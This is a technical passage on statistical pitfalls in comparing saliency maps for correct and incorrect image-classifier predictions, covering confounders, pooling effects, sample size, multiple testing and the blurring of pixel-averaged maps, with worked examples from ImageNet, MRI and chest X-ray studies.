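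When the true class is fixed, species can't account for a difference between the detected and missed wolves, but pose, lighting or background can. Part of the difference may also follow from how the groups and maps are defined. Suppose the maps explain the wolf-minus-husky margin, using integrated gradients with a baseline at which that margin is zero. The entries of each map then add up to the margin, which is positive for every detected wolf and negative for every missed one, so the misses must have lower totals. Which parts of the image the shortfall comes from can still be informative.

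With the predicted class fixed, the species differs between the groups, which creates a selection effect. Suppose the animal contributes +1 to the wolf-minus-husky margin if it is a wolf and −1 if it is a husky, and snow adds 2 wherever it appears. The network then classifies every wolf as a wolf, but it classifies a husky as a wolf only if there is snow. If half the wolves stand in snow, the snow contributes 1 on average to the correct detections and 2 to the false alarms, even though the network uses snow in the same way in every photograph. A larger average contribution in the false alarms therefore does not necessarily mean that the network uses the feature only when it is wrong.

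Only the predicted-class comparison can be used once a classifier is deployed. When the classifier labels a new photograph "wolf", we know that it belongs with the 110 images labelled wolf, but not whether it is a correct detection or a false alarm. To use the other comparison, we would already have to know that the photograph shows a wolf.

A comparison of correct and incorrect predictions can fix the true class by accident. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026) compares Grad-CAM maps for four correctly classified and four misclassified retinal scans. The scans came from the first ten batches of a test set sorted by class, so all eight show the same condition, an abnormal growth of blood vessels called CNV. Each map explains the score of the predicted class, which is CNV for the four correct scans and another class for the four errors.

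### NormLIME's importance scores for each predicted class

Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2020), in *NormLime*, built class summaries by grouping LIME explanations according to the predicted class. The explanation of image $x$ has a weight $w_{x,i}$ for each feature $i$ (here, a pixel), and a cap limits how many weights can differ from zero. Let $E_y(i)$ be the set of images that the network assigned to class $y$ and whose explanation uses feature $i$. The importance of the feature for that class is

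$$S_y(i)=\frac{1}{|E_y(i)|}\sum_{x\in E_y(i)}\frac{|w_{x,i}|}{\lVert w_x\rVert_1}\,|w_{x,i}|$$

where $\lVert w_x\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights in that image's explanation. The fraction is the feature's share of the explanation, so a weight counts for more when it dominates its own image.

Ahern and colleagues tested these summaries on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They recruited people online who had graduate degrees and asked them which of four maps best highlighted the pixels that distinguish a given digit from the other nine. In the 83 surveys that passed the attention checks, NormLIME received 939 votes and LIME's own way of combining explanations received 438. The other two methods compute gradients on many noisy copies of an image. VarGrad, which takes the variance of those gradients, received 151 votes, and SmoothGrad, which averages their squares,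 received 132.

The votes show that NormLIME's maps matched people's idea of what makes a 3 a 3, which isn't necessarily what the network used. The gradient methods were also at a disadvantage, since each of their class maps averaged only ten images. In a separate test that relied less on human judgement, Ahern and colleagues removed the half of the pixels that NormLIME ranked lowest and retrained the network, which lost no accuracy. SHAP did equally well at that level, and both SHAP and LIME did better than NormLIME once 60% or more of the pixels were removed.

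None of this analysis concerned errors, and the network was 99% accurate, so nearly every image in each predicted class was classified correctly. One could split $E_y(i)$ again into right and wrong predictions, but the formula then needs care because it averages only over explanations that use the feature. If the absolute weights in each explanation add up to 1, a pixel with a weight of 0.2 in all 100 explanations of a group has an importance of 0.04, while a pixel with a weight of 0.5 in one explanation and zero in the other 99 has an importance of 0.25. In a small group of errors, one unusual image could therefore put its pixels at the top of the ranking. Reporting how many explanations use each feature would show when this happens.

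Rizzi, Di Francescomarino and colleagues (2023), in *Explain, Adapt and Retrain*, did split explanations by both prediction and correctness, for records of business processes such as insurance claims. They sorted SHAP explanations into the four outcomes and looked for combinations of feature values that often had a large influence within each. They then scored each combination by how much more common it was among wrong predictions than right ones, separately for positive and negative predictions:

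$$M=\frac{\text{wrong predictions with the combination}}{\text{all wrong predictions}}-\frac{\text{right predictions with the combination}}{\text{all right predictions}}$$

If snow appeared in 24 of the 30 false alarms for "wolf" and 40 of the 80 correct detections, its score would be 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. This calculation is easy for claims because a column such as "customer type" means the same thing in every record. Photographs have no such columns, so someone first has to mark which ones contain snow.

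### A difference that exists in no class

It is tempting to skip the grouping by class and compare all right predictions with all wrong ones, which at least gives larger groups. Suppose that the share of attribution falling on the object is 0.8 for class A and 0.4 for class B, whether the prediction is right or wrong, and that the network finds B much harder:

| | Right predictions | Wrong predictions | Share on object when right | Share on object when wrong |
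|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 900 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Class B | 500 | 500 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Both pooled | 1,400 | 600 | 0.66 | 0.47 |

Class A has more concentrated maps and makes up 64% of the right predictions but only 17% of the wrong ones. The bottom row alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the network relies less on the object when it makes mistakes. The arithmetic is the same whether A and B are true classes or predicted classes.

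One can separate the two sources of a pooled difference. Let $\mu_c^R$ and $\mu_c^W$ be the averages for right and wrong predictions in class $c$, and let $\pi_c^R$ and $\pi_c^W$ be the class's share of all right and all wrong predictions. Then

$$\mu^R-\mu^W=\sum_c \pi_c^W\,(\mu_c^R-\mu_c^W)+\sum_c(\pi_c^R-\pi_c^W)\,\mu_c^R$$

The left-hand side is the pooled difference. The first sum on the right contains the differences within classes, and the second comes entirely from the mix of classes. In the example, the first sum is 0 and the second is 0.19. Pooling can also hide a real difference, or reverse its direction, if the mix of classes has the opposite effect. Averaging the within-class differences avoids these problems because each class then has the same weight in both groups.

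The problem also occurs with real data. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested a map-based warning of errors. When they pooled all diagnoses, it scored 0.484 at one hospital and 0.618 at another (0.5 is chance), but the median scores within single diagnoses were 0.51 and 0.53.

Pooling across networks has the same effect. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) used ImageNet photographs and 15 networks to test whether networks need more of an image to reach a wrong answer than a right one. Their tool covers parts of the image to rank the pixels by importance, then restores them in that order until the network returns to its original prediction. The older Inception networks needed about 24% of the image and made more mistakes than several newer networks,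 which needed 5 to 8%.

Pooling all 15 networks would give an average of 12.0% of the image for right predictions and 16.1% for wrong ones, based on the averages and accuracies that Kelly and colleagues list for each network. Much of this gap of about 4 percentage points only reflects which networks make the most errors. Kelly and colleagues therefore fitted a mixed linear model, a regression that allows for differences between networks, and the gap shrank to 2.6 points. The remaining gap is small, but wrong predictions had the larger average in all 15 networks. The researchers didn't control for confidence, and they couldn't have compared right and wrong predictions within each class because they had only 500 labelled photographs for a thousand classes.

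### Confidence, object size, extra objects and wrong labels

Comparing right and wrong predictions within a class removes class as a confounder (something that differs between the two groups and also affects the maps). Confidence is another confounder. It tends to be lower on wrong predictions, and it affects the strength of maps computed from the probability or the loss. The usual remedy is to compare right and wrong predictions with similar confidence.

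Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, sampled images in a way that shows both the remedy and the problem. They wanted to know whether maps help people judge if a network is right, and built three sets from ResNet-34's predictions on ImageNet, each with 50 right and 50 wrong ones:

| Set | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
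| Easy | 0.8 to 1.0 | below 0.3 |
| Medium | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Hard | below 0.3 | 0.8 to 1.0 |

Only the medium set would allow a fair comparison of maps, because in the other two, any difference between the maps for correct and incorrect predictions could equally be due to a difference in confidence.

Matching the groups on confidence is essential if the aim is to learn whether maps reveal errors that the confidence score doesn't. But it may remove part of the answer if the aim is to describe how errors come about. For example, a half-hidden wolf can produce a scattered map, low confidence and a mistake, and matching on confidence would then discard much of the effect of the wolf being half hidden. I would report both the matched and unmatched comparisons, since the difference between them is informative.

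Object size affects the share of attribution that falls on the object. A map spread evenly over an image puts 60% of its attribution on an object that fills 60% of the frame, and 20% on one that fills 20%. If errors are more common on small objects, the maps for misclassified images will seem less focused even when they aren't. One remedy is to drop images with large objects. *Score-CAM* (2019) excluded images where the object filled more than half the frame, and *Restricting the Flow* (2020) kept only images where the box around the object covered less than a third.

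Another remedy is to divide the attribution's share by the object's share of the image, as Chapagai and colleagues do for the chest, so that an even map always scores 1. The maximum score still depends on the object's size. It is 5 for an object filling 20% of the image and 1.67 for one filling 60%. Matching images by object size within each class is safer. Outliers can also distort the sum of attribution inside a box. *Restricting the Flow* reports that on ResNet-50, a few pixels with extreme values were enough to make plain gradients rank as the best method. Its alternative is to take the *n* top-ranked pixels, where *n* is the number of pixels in the box, and count how many fall inside.

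The boxes mark the object of the true class, so Nguyen and colleagues left misclassified images out of their box-based measurements. When a network mistakes a husky for a wolf, the image has no wolf to draw a box around, so the measurement uses the husky's box. That may be acceptable when the image contains one animal, but not when the network responded to a different object.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) and found that a third of them deserve more than one label. One photograph with the official label "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone. A network that answers "computer keyboard" counts as wrong, and its map will probably highlight the keyboard instead of the mouse, even though the keyboard is the right place to look for that answer. In an example from *What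 Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), a scene contained two recognisable classes, and the masks for the two classes picked out visibly different regions.

Two networks can also rely on similar parts of an image when only one of them is scored as correct. For one photograph labelled "home theater", Kelly and colleagues found that two networks relied on pixel regions of similar size and position, but one answered "home theater", which counted as correct, and the other answered "television", which did not.

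The simplest remedy is to keep only images with a single valid label, of which Volkov and colleagues found 31,448. They also cropped images so that each crop contains exactly one labelled object. But cropping changes the predictions enough that the accuracy of EVA-02, the best network in their comparison, fell from 91% on whole images to 78% on the crops. Anyone using the crops would have to sort the predictions into right and wrong again.

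Wrong labels are harder to deal with because they move images between the groups. Volkov and colleagues judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect, including 3.8% of images that contain no object from any ImageNet class. In *ChannelExplorer* (2025), a sample of 50 images labelled "tiger cat" included a cluster of tigers. If a network classifies one of these tigers correctly, the benchmark counts an error, although the attribution map may look just like that of a tiger with the right label.

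Figures from Volkov and colleagues imply that EVA-02 disagreed with the original label on roughly 4,200 images, excluding those with no valid object. On at least about 1,400 of these, a third of its apparent errors, its answer was correct under the new labels. That minimum counts only images whose original label Volkov and colleagues rejected, so it omits cases like the keyboard, where the original label and the network's answer are both valid. EVA-02's overall accuracy hardly changed under the new labels (from 91.33% to 91.38%), so a similar number of its apparently correct answers must have matched a wrong label.

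If a fraction $q$ of the "wrong" group is really right, and a fraction $r$ of the "right" group is really wrong, and these images have typical maps for what they really are, the observed difference is

$$(1-q-r)\,(\mu^R-\mu^W)$$

A true difference of 0.30 would appear as 0.19 if $q$ were one third and $r$ were 3%, which are roughly the lowest values that the EVA-02 figures allow. Label errors of this kind weaken a real difference instead of creating a false one. But mislabelled images aren't always typical, and when they contain several objects, the bias can be in either direction.

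The remedy is to have people audit the images. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, flagged ImageNet images on which two strong networks both confidently disagreed with the label. Annotators then judged whether the label was wrong, the label and a network's answer were both right, only the label was right, or it was impossible to tell. Of the flagged images that an earlier method had not flagged, about two thirds had a label problem. For a comparison of maps, auditors should check a sample of the right predictions as well as the wrong ones, preferably without seeing the maps or the network's answer.

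Hao and colleagues also found that the more confident the networks were in an apparent error, the more often the label was wrong. The labels should therefore be checked before matching predictions on confidence. Otherwise, if one compares right and wrong predictions that all have confidence above 0.8, many of the "errors" may be correct answers with bad labels, and the two groups will look alike for that reason.

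*ImageNet-X* (2022) offers a way to decide which other confounders need attention. Annotators recorded how each photograph differed from typical ones of its class, for example in pose, in lighting, or because something blocked the object. A factor's error ratio is the error rate on images with that factor divided by the overall error rate, so a ratio of 2 means that the network errs twice as often on those images as it does overall. Texture, subcategory (such as an unusual breed) and blocked objects were most strongly associated with mistakes. A factor with a ratio near 1 is about equally common among right and wrong predictions, so it can't bias the comparison much.

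### Too few errors and too many classes

Comparing within classes, matching on confidence and discarding bad labels all shrink the groups, and accurate networks make few errors to begin with. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class, so a network with 91% accuracy makes four or five errors in a typical class, and perhaps three of those remain after a label audit.

If the measurements have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in both groups, the standard error of the difference between $n_R$ right and $n_W$ wrong predictions is

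$$\mathrm{SE}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_R}+\frac{1}{n_W}}$$

The uncertainty in the difference between the groups depends mostly on the size of the smaller one. With a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.2$ in each group, 46 right predictions and 4 wrong ones, the standard error is 0.10, so a difference of 0.2 in the share of attribution on the object could easily be chance. Adding a thousand more correctly classified images would barely reduce the standard error. Chapagai and colleagues required at least 20 right and 20 wrong predictions before they analysed a diagnosis separately, and their intervals were still wide.

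Averaging the within-class differences over many classes compensates for the small number of wrong predictions in each. If each class has the weight $n_Rn_W/(n_R+n_W)$, a thousand classes with 46 right and 4 wrong predictions each give a standard error of about 0.003. That is precise enough to detect a small difference for the network as a whole, but the average doesn't show which classes are responsible.

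A bootstrap gives an interval without assuming a particular distribution. One draws a new sample of the same size from the images, with replacement, recomputes the difference, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The bootstrap is unreliable for very small groups, since a group of four misclassified images has only 35 different resamples.

Resampling should use independent units. Pixels within a map are not independent, and images may not be either. The main hospital in the radiograph study contributed 21,834 test images from 6,161 patients, an average of 3.5 per patient, so Chapagai and colleagues resampled patients. If all of a patient's images gave the same result, treating them as independent would make the interval about half as wide as it should be. Likewise, when several networks classify the same photographs, the resampling should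 draw photographs and keep all the networks' results for each photograph together.

Testing every class separately also produces false discoveries. With a thousand classes and the usual 5% threshold, about 50 would show a "significant" difference even if none existed. The Bonferroni correction, which Kelly and colleagues used, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.00005 here. Holm's method, which Chapagai and colleagues used, is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with that threshold, the next smallest with 0.05/999, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

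Under either correction, some classes cannot reach significance. Suppose a class has 47 right predictions and 3 wrong ones, and all three errors have lower values than every correct prediction. There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 images out of 50, so the smallest p-value an exact two-sided rank test can give is 2/19,600, or about 0.0001, which is still twice the Bonferroni threshold. It makes sense to choose in advance a few classes with enough errors, or to combine related ones such as dog breeds. Testing 20 image regions in each class would multiply the number of tests by 20.

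No correction for multiple comparisons covers patterns that people notice while browsing maps, because nobody knows how many other patterns they would have noticed. Such patterns need to be tested on images that were not used to find them. Chapagai and colleagues split their main hospital's test patients in half, fitted their error detectors on one half and evaluated them on the other, and labelled the analyses they added later as exploratory. Rizzi and colleagues drew their explanations from records that the classifier had not trained on. Training images are a poor substitute because a network may classify nearly all of them correctly, and many of the remaining errors may be due to incorrect labels.

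Splitting the 30 huskies that the network called wolf leaves 15 images for noticing the snow and 15 for testing whether the pattern holds. The test should use the same measure, region and explained output that suggested the pattern. If 15 images are too few, it is better to collect more photographs of huskies, with and without snow.

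## Averaging maps pixel by pixel, and why it fails on ordinary photographs

The simplest summary of each group is its mean map, the pixel-by-pixel average. Averaging suits brain scans because researchers routinely warp each scan to match a standard template. According to Eitel, Weygandt and colleagues (2020), in *Harnessing Spatial Homogeneity of Neuroimaging Data*, the aim is for each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) to contain approximately the same brain region in every scan. They used this alignment by giving a network separate filters for different parts of the brain, which raised accuracy in most of their tests. The same design would make little sense for photographs, where a cat's ear can appear anywhere in the image.

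### Mean maps of Alzheimer's scans

In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) computed mean maps for a network that detects Alzheimer's disease. They used 969 MRI scans from 193 patients and 151 healthy people, and aligned them to one template. Many people had several scans, so the researchers put all of each person's scans in either the training set or the test set. The network had four convolutional blocks followed by two ordinary layers, and it classified 87.96% of the test scans correctly.

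They then averaged the test maps separately for the four outcomes:

| Outcome for "Alzheimer's" | Scans in the average |
|---|---|
| Correct detections | Patients classified as having Alzheimer's |
| False alarms | Healthy people classified as having Alzheimer's |
| Correct rejections | Healthy people classified as healthy |
| Misses | Patients classified as healthy |

(The preprint of the same paper accidentally runs the two middle rows together, so that its false-alarm map seems to come from healthy people classified as healthy.)

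One set of maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Every LRP map explained the network's output for Alzheimer's, even when the network had classified the scan as healthy, so the four averages show the same quantity. In the version of LRP that Böhle and colleagues used, a unit with relevance $R_j$ divides $(1+\beta)R_j$ among its positive inputs, in proportion to their size, and $-\beta R_j$ among its negative ones. They set $\beta=0$ for the four mean maps, so relevance passes only to positive inputs.

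The false alarms generally showed relevance in similar areas to the correct detections, but less of it. Böhle and colleagues suggest that the network found structures in these healthy brains that correlate with Alzheimer's, although the evidence was less compelling than in patients.

A simpler explanation for the difference in strength is that the network's average output was lower for the false alarms. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* points out, for the same rule, that the relevance in a map adds up to the output it explains. Here that output appears to be the probability of Alzheimer's, since Böhle and colleagues give the typical range for healthy people as 0 to 0.5. Each mean map would then add up to its group's average probability. If the false alarms averaged 0.70 and the correct detections 0.95, the false-alarm map would be 26% weaker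 even if the network had used the same areas in the same proportions. Dividing each map by its total before averaging would remove this effect.

The same arithmetic makes the maps of correct rejections and misses faint, because their probabilities are below 0.5. A later review, *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, cites the study as showing that LRP maps distinguish the classes better than guided backpropagation maps. At least some of that advantage comes from the output value LRP starts from.

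The choice of $\beta$ may also help explain why the relevance fell in similar areas. In their later study, Eitel and colleagues used $\beta=4$ because earlier research had found that this value made the calculation less prone to converging to a rank-1 matrix. In the rank-1 case, an image's relevance pattern is the same whichever output the calculation starts from, and only its strength changes. This can't fully explain the Alzheimer's maps, because they varied a great deal between people. But the pattern in a false alarm may depend less on the network's final decision than it seems to.

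Böhle and colleagues have evidence that the LRP maps reflect anatomy. Alzheimer's shrinks the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, and among the correct detections, smaller hippocampi tended to receive more relevance (a correlation of −0.56). The correlation for guided backpropagation was 0.10 and not significant. But if a small hippocampus raises the predicted probability, it could also raise the relevance of every other region. Comparing each region's share of the relevance would show whether the effect is specific to the hippocampus.

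Guided backpropagation produced the strongest maps for wrong predictions, especially false alarms. Böhle and colleagues think that small changes to these scans might easily have altered the network's decision. They add that the highlighted areas were widely spread and need not contain positive evidence for Alzheimer's.

Differentiating a probability instead of a class score introduces a factor of $p(1-p)$, which could have contributed to this result. Böhle and colleagues write only that they took the gradient of the "output", but their network's output layer is a softmax. *Visualizing Convolutional Networks for MRI-based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (Rieke, Eitel and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study by the same group on the same 969 scans, specifies the gradient of the output probability. Guided backpropagation preserves this factor, because multiplying every value by a positive number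 doesn't change which values are negative and set to zero. A false alarm with a probability of 0.6 would therefore have a map about five times as strong as a correct detection at 0.95, all else being equal. Repeating the analysis with the margin between the two class scores would show how much of the difference remains.

There were also only about 21 errors, split between false alarms and misses, because the test set had 172 scans from 60 people and the accuracy was 87.96%. At three scans per person, those errors could have come from as few as seven people. Böhle and colleagues compared the four maps by eye and gave no intervals, so one or two unusual brains might have shaped the false-alarm map.

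Rieke and colleagues found that two groups can look different with one method and alike with another. They averaged maps for patients and healthy people without separating correct from incorrect predictions. With plain gradients, the middle temporal gyrus (a fold on the side of the brain) received 6.1% of the total in both groups. With occlusion, it received 12.1% in patients and 6.2% in healthy people. The researchers suspect that some of the differences under occlusion are artificial, because the network may respond to the blank patch as if it were shrunken brain tissue.

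Even on well-aligned scans, a mean map may not resemble any individual's map. Böhle and colleagues picked out two patients to whom the network had assigned a probability of Alzheimer's above 90%. The relevance was mostly in the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus, in one patient, and mostly in frontal areas and the upper temporal lobe in the other. If half the patients were like the first and half like the second, the mean map would highlight both sets of areas at half strength. The mean map could look the same if the network used both sets in every patient.

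### Centred digits

The handwritten digits in MNIST are the simplest case because they all have a standard size and sit in the centre of the frame. *Saliency Generation with MNIST Dataset*, a tutorial for the xaitk-saliency software toolkit, covers each part of 20 such images in turn with a two-by-two-pixel window and records the effect on the output for each of the ten digits. It then averages the 20 maps for each output.

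The tutorial's first classifier is a logistic regression, which has one weight per pixel for each class. The mean maps show the rough shapes of the digits, as the weights do. All ten mean maps use the same 20 images and differ only in which class's output they explain, so the map for "3" isn't an average over images of threes.

This classifier is simple enough to work out what a split by correctness would show. If covering a pixel sets its value $x_i$ to zero, the score for class $k$ falls by $w_{k,i}x_i$, where $w_{k,i}$ is the weight. The difference between the mean maps for right and wrong predictions is then

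$$\bar A_k(R)_i-\bar A_k(W)_i=w_{k,i}\,(\bar x_i^R-\bar x_i^W)$$

where $\bar x_i^R$ and $\bar x_i^W$ are the average pixel values in the two groups. The weights are the same for every image, so any difference comes from how people wrote the digits. If the misclassified threes lean to the right, for example, the two mean maps will differ along the edges of the strokes, even though the classifier applies the same rule to all of them.

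The tutorial's second classifier is a small neural network, and its mean maps are mostly negative. The tutorial takes this as a sign that the network has learned where ink is absent more than where it is present. However, the code explains scores for the logistic regression and probabilities for the neural network. When an image shows another digit, such as a 7, the probability of "3" is already close to zero, so covering pixels can raise it but hardly lower it. Most of the 20 images show other digits, so the use of probabilities may account for some of the negative values.

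### Shortcuts in a fixed corner and on chest X-rays

*Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) splits mean maps by correctness in datasets with a deliberately built-in shortcut. In the synthetic images, the network had to learn to tell whether there were one or two crosses, which could appear anywhere. In the training images, a box always appeared in the bottom left corner when there was one cross and in the bottom right corner when there were two. The test images reversed the corners, so a network that used the box would be wrong nearly every time.

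This happened with ordinary training, where the network's AUC on new images was 0. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means that every negative image scored higher than every positive one.

Viviano and colleagues also built two tasks from real chest X-rays. In the first, the network had to detect an enlarged heart in images from two hospital collections, and 90% of the positive training images came from the same collection. In the second, it had to detect pneumonia in images taken from the front or the back, and 90% of the positive training images were taken from the same side. The test sets reversed both correlations. They also made versions of both tasks without the correlation.

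To make the mean maps, they computed integrated gradients, took absolute values, smoothed them and applied a threshold at the 50th percentile. They then averaged the maps over ten networks trained from different random starting points, separately for correct and incorrect predictions. The two averages obviously differed for the synthetic images. For the X-rays, the researchers saw no such pattern, with or without the built-in correlation.

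A mean map suits the synthetic images because the box stays in a corner while the crosses move around, so attribution to the box builds up in one place and attribution to the crosses spreads out. But the obvious difference between the mean maps for correct and incorrect predictions may come from comparing different networks, rather than one network's right and wrong answers. For training methods that gave inconsistent results, the correct predictions may come mostly from networks that learned to count crosses, and the incorrect ones from networks that learned to look for the box.

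The shortcut could have contributed to the errors even though there is no visible difference on the X-rays. Suppose a feature at the image's edge identifies the hospital. It adds 2 to the score for "enlarged heart" at hospital A and subtracts 2 at hospital B, so the network detects many of the patients from A and misses many of those from B. At the edge, the mean signed maps would be +2 for the detected patients and −2 for the missed ones, but both would be 2 if the maps used absolute values.

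A difference between hospitals, such as overall brightness, may also be spread over the whole image, in which case no region would stand out. Viviano and colleagues conclude that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a specific location in the image. X-rays are also only roughly aligned, because hearts and lungs differ in size and position from patient to patient.

The main experiment in the study was about whether better maps go with better generalisation. Viviano and colleagues used masks that marked the relevant part of each image, and tried five ways of training a network to ignore the rest:

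- "Masked" training shuffles the pixels outside the mask.
- ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal activity on the shuffled and the original image.
- The adversarial method trains a second network to tell those two kinds of activity apart, and trains the classifier to fool it.
- GradMask and RRR ("right for the right reasons") penalise gradients outside the mask.

To score a map, the researchers selected as many of its top pixels as the mask contained, then divided the area that the two shared by the total area that they covered. A perfect match scores 1. The results for integrated gradients, on the test sets with reversed correlations, were:

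| Training method | Hospital task: AUC | Hospital task: map overlap | View task: AUC | View task: map overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On the view task, ActDiff had the best AUC but the worst overlap. On the hospital task, masked training gave the best AUC but much less overlap than ActDiff or GradMask. AUC and overlap rose together on the synthetic images, but Viviano and colleagues found no such relationship on the X-rays, and they now doubt that maps can show whether a network has learned a shortcut. They caution that their datasets were small and that the shifts between training and test data were large.

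The contrast probably arises because the box in the synthetic images was always outside the mask, whereas the lungs themselves may reveal which hospital or view an X-ray came from. In that case, a map that falls on the lungs could still reflect a shortcut. Similarly, if the mean maps for right and wrong predictions both fall on the lungs, the network may still have used different evidence there.

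### How movement blurs the mean map

In ordinary photographs, objects can be almost anywhere. Suppose the network always responds to an object in the same way, so that each attribution map is one fixed pattern $T$, shifted to the object's position $t_x$ in image $x$. The attribution at pixel $u$ is then $T(u-t_x)$, and the mean map is

$$\bar A(G)_u=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x\in G}T(u-t_x)=\sum_t q_G(t)\,T(u-t)$$

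where $q_G(t)$ is the fraction of images in group $G$ with the object at position $t$. The last expression is a convolution, the same operation that photo-editing software uses to blur a picture. The mean map is therefore the pattern blurred by the distribution of the object's positions. If the object never moves, the blur vanishes and the mean map is $T$ itself.

A watermark shows how strong the effect can be. Take an image of 224 by 224 pixels with a mark of 20 by 20 pixels. The mark covers 0.8% of the image, but suppose it receives 60% of the attribution every time, with the other 40% spread evenly over the remaining pixels. If the attribution were spread evenly over the whole image, each pixel would receive 1/50,176 of it. Taking that as a level of 1, each pixel of the mark has a level of

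$$\frac{0.6/400}{1/50{,}176}\approx 75$$

and every other pixel has a level of 0.4. The mean map over many images depends on where the mark appears:

| Position of the mark | Highest level in the mean map |
|---|---|
| Always the same place | 75 |
| Each of the four corners equally often | 19 |
| Anywhere in the image | 1.1 |

If the mark is equally likely to be in any of the four corners, the mean in each corner is ¼ × 75 + ¾ × 0.4, or about 19, which would still be easy to see. If the mark can be anywhere, there are 205 × 205 possible positions, and only 400 of them, just under 1%, cover a given pixel away from the edges. The mean map is then almost flat, even though the network relies on the watermark as heavily as in the other two cases.

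Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, make the same point using the example of a watermark that gives away which photographs show horses. Averaging would hide the watermark if its position varied. They mention that in PASCAL VOC, a real dataset, 15 to 20% of the horse images had watermarks. If only 20% of the images had the mark and the other maps were flat, the level in the averaged map would be about 16 where the mark was if its position were fixed, and under 5 in each corner if it varied among the four corners.

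The figures in the table hold only for a very large group. In a small group, the marks don't even out. With 30 false alarms, each mark leaves a faint square in the mean map at a level of about 2.9, and two overlapping marks reach 5.4. With 80 correct detections, these levels are 1.3 and 2.3. The mean map of the errors would therefore look patchier and have higher peaks only because there are fewer errors. Anyone who expects the network to rely on odd parts of the image when it is wrong could easily take these patches as confirmation.

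Photographers often put the subject near the middle, so its position varies less than that of a mark that can be anywhere, but averaging still blurs the map a lot. Suppose each map has a bell-shaped spot on a wolf's head with a standard deviation of 10 pixels in each direction, and the position of the head varies around the centre with a standard deviation of 40. The variances add, so the spot in the mean map has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10^2+40^2}\approx 41$ pixels, and its peak is 1/17 as high as in a single map.

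If the network instead used a larger part of the wolf, with a standard deviation of 20 pixels, the spot in the mean map would have a standard deviation of 45 pixels. For the same total attribution, the head's peak is four times as high as the larger region's in single maps, but only 18% higher in the mean maps. If the network used the head when it was right and most of the body when it was wrong, the mean maps for right and wrong predictions would show much the same blob in the middle.

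The formula also explains why averaging works better on brain scans. If a region's pattern has a standard deviation of 5 millimetres in each direction and the alignment is off by about 2 millimetres, averaging widens the pattern only to 5.4 millimetres and lowers its peak by 20%. But Böhle and colleagues warn that the template matches a person's anatomy imperfectly, and that the match is probably worse in Alzheimer's patients because their brains have shrunk. If the error were 4 millimetres in patients and 2 millimetres in healthy people, the peak in the patients' mean map would be about 40% lower, even if the individual patterns were identical.

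### Different mean maps from the same behaviour

Movement can also create a difference between groups where the network's behaviour is the same. If the pattern $T$ is the same in groups $G$ and $H$, the difference between their mean maps is

$$\bar A(G)_u-\bar A(H)_u=\sum_t\big(q_G(t)-q_H(t)\big)\,T(u-t)$$

which depends on where the objects are. Suppose all the correct detections come from a website that puts its watermark in the top left corner, and all the false alarms come from one that puts it in the bottom right. In the top left corner, the mean map has a level of 75 for the correct detections and 0.4 for the false alarms. In the bottom right, it is the other way round. The two maps could hardly look more different, yet the watermark receives 60% of the attribution in every image.

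A more realistic example is a network that detects wolves in the middle of the picture but misses many near the left edge. If the attribution falls on the wolf whether or not the network detects it, the mean map would be brightest in the centre for the detected wolves and on the left for the missed ones. A reader who saw only the mean maps could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network misses wolves because it relies on the background.

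One can check for this by outlining the object in every image and averaging the outlines in each group. Viviano and colleagues show such an average, with the mean mask laid over the mean image. If the average outlines differ between right and wrong predictions in the same way as the mean maps do, the objects' positions may fully explain the difference between the maps. But once the outlines exist, measuring how much attribution falls inside each one is more informative, and this is the idea behind comparing named regions.

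Another possible fix is to centre the object in each map before averaging, which corrects for position but not for pose. If one wolf faces left and another faces right, the head of the first lines up with the tail of the second. Warping the maps would require matching the parts of the two animals, but half of one wolf may be hidden behind a tree. Brain scans avoid most of these problems because every brain has much the same parts in the same arrangement, and the scanner records all of them.

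### Why averaging works for tables

Hinns and Martens note that several methods explain a model of tabular data by averaging the attributions of individual rows. This works because each column means the same thing in every row, as in a table of insurance claims. Positive and negative effects can still cancel out, but each average describes a single feature.

Suppose a bank's model predicts loan repayments from a table with 50 columns, and income receives 60% of the attribution in every row. The income column then averages 60%. If someone shuffled the columns separately in each row before averaging, income would land in a random column each time, and every column would average about 2%. The model would still depend on income just as much, but the averages wouldn't show it. Averaging attribution maps pixel by pixel causes a similar problem because objects appear in different places in different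 photographs, though not quite so randomly. One could undo the shuffling in the table if the column names had moved with the values, but pixels have no such names.

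## Comparing photographs by named regions and by clusters of maps

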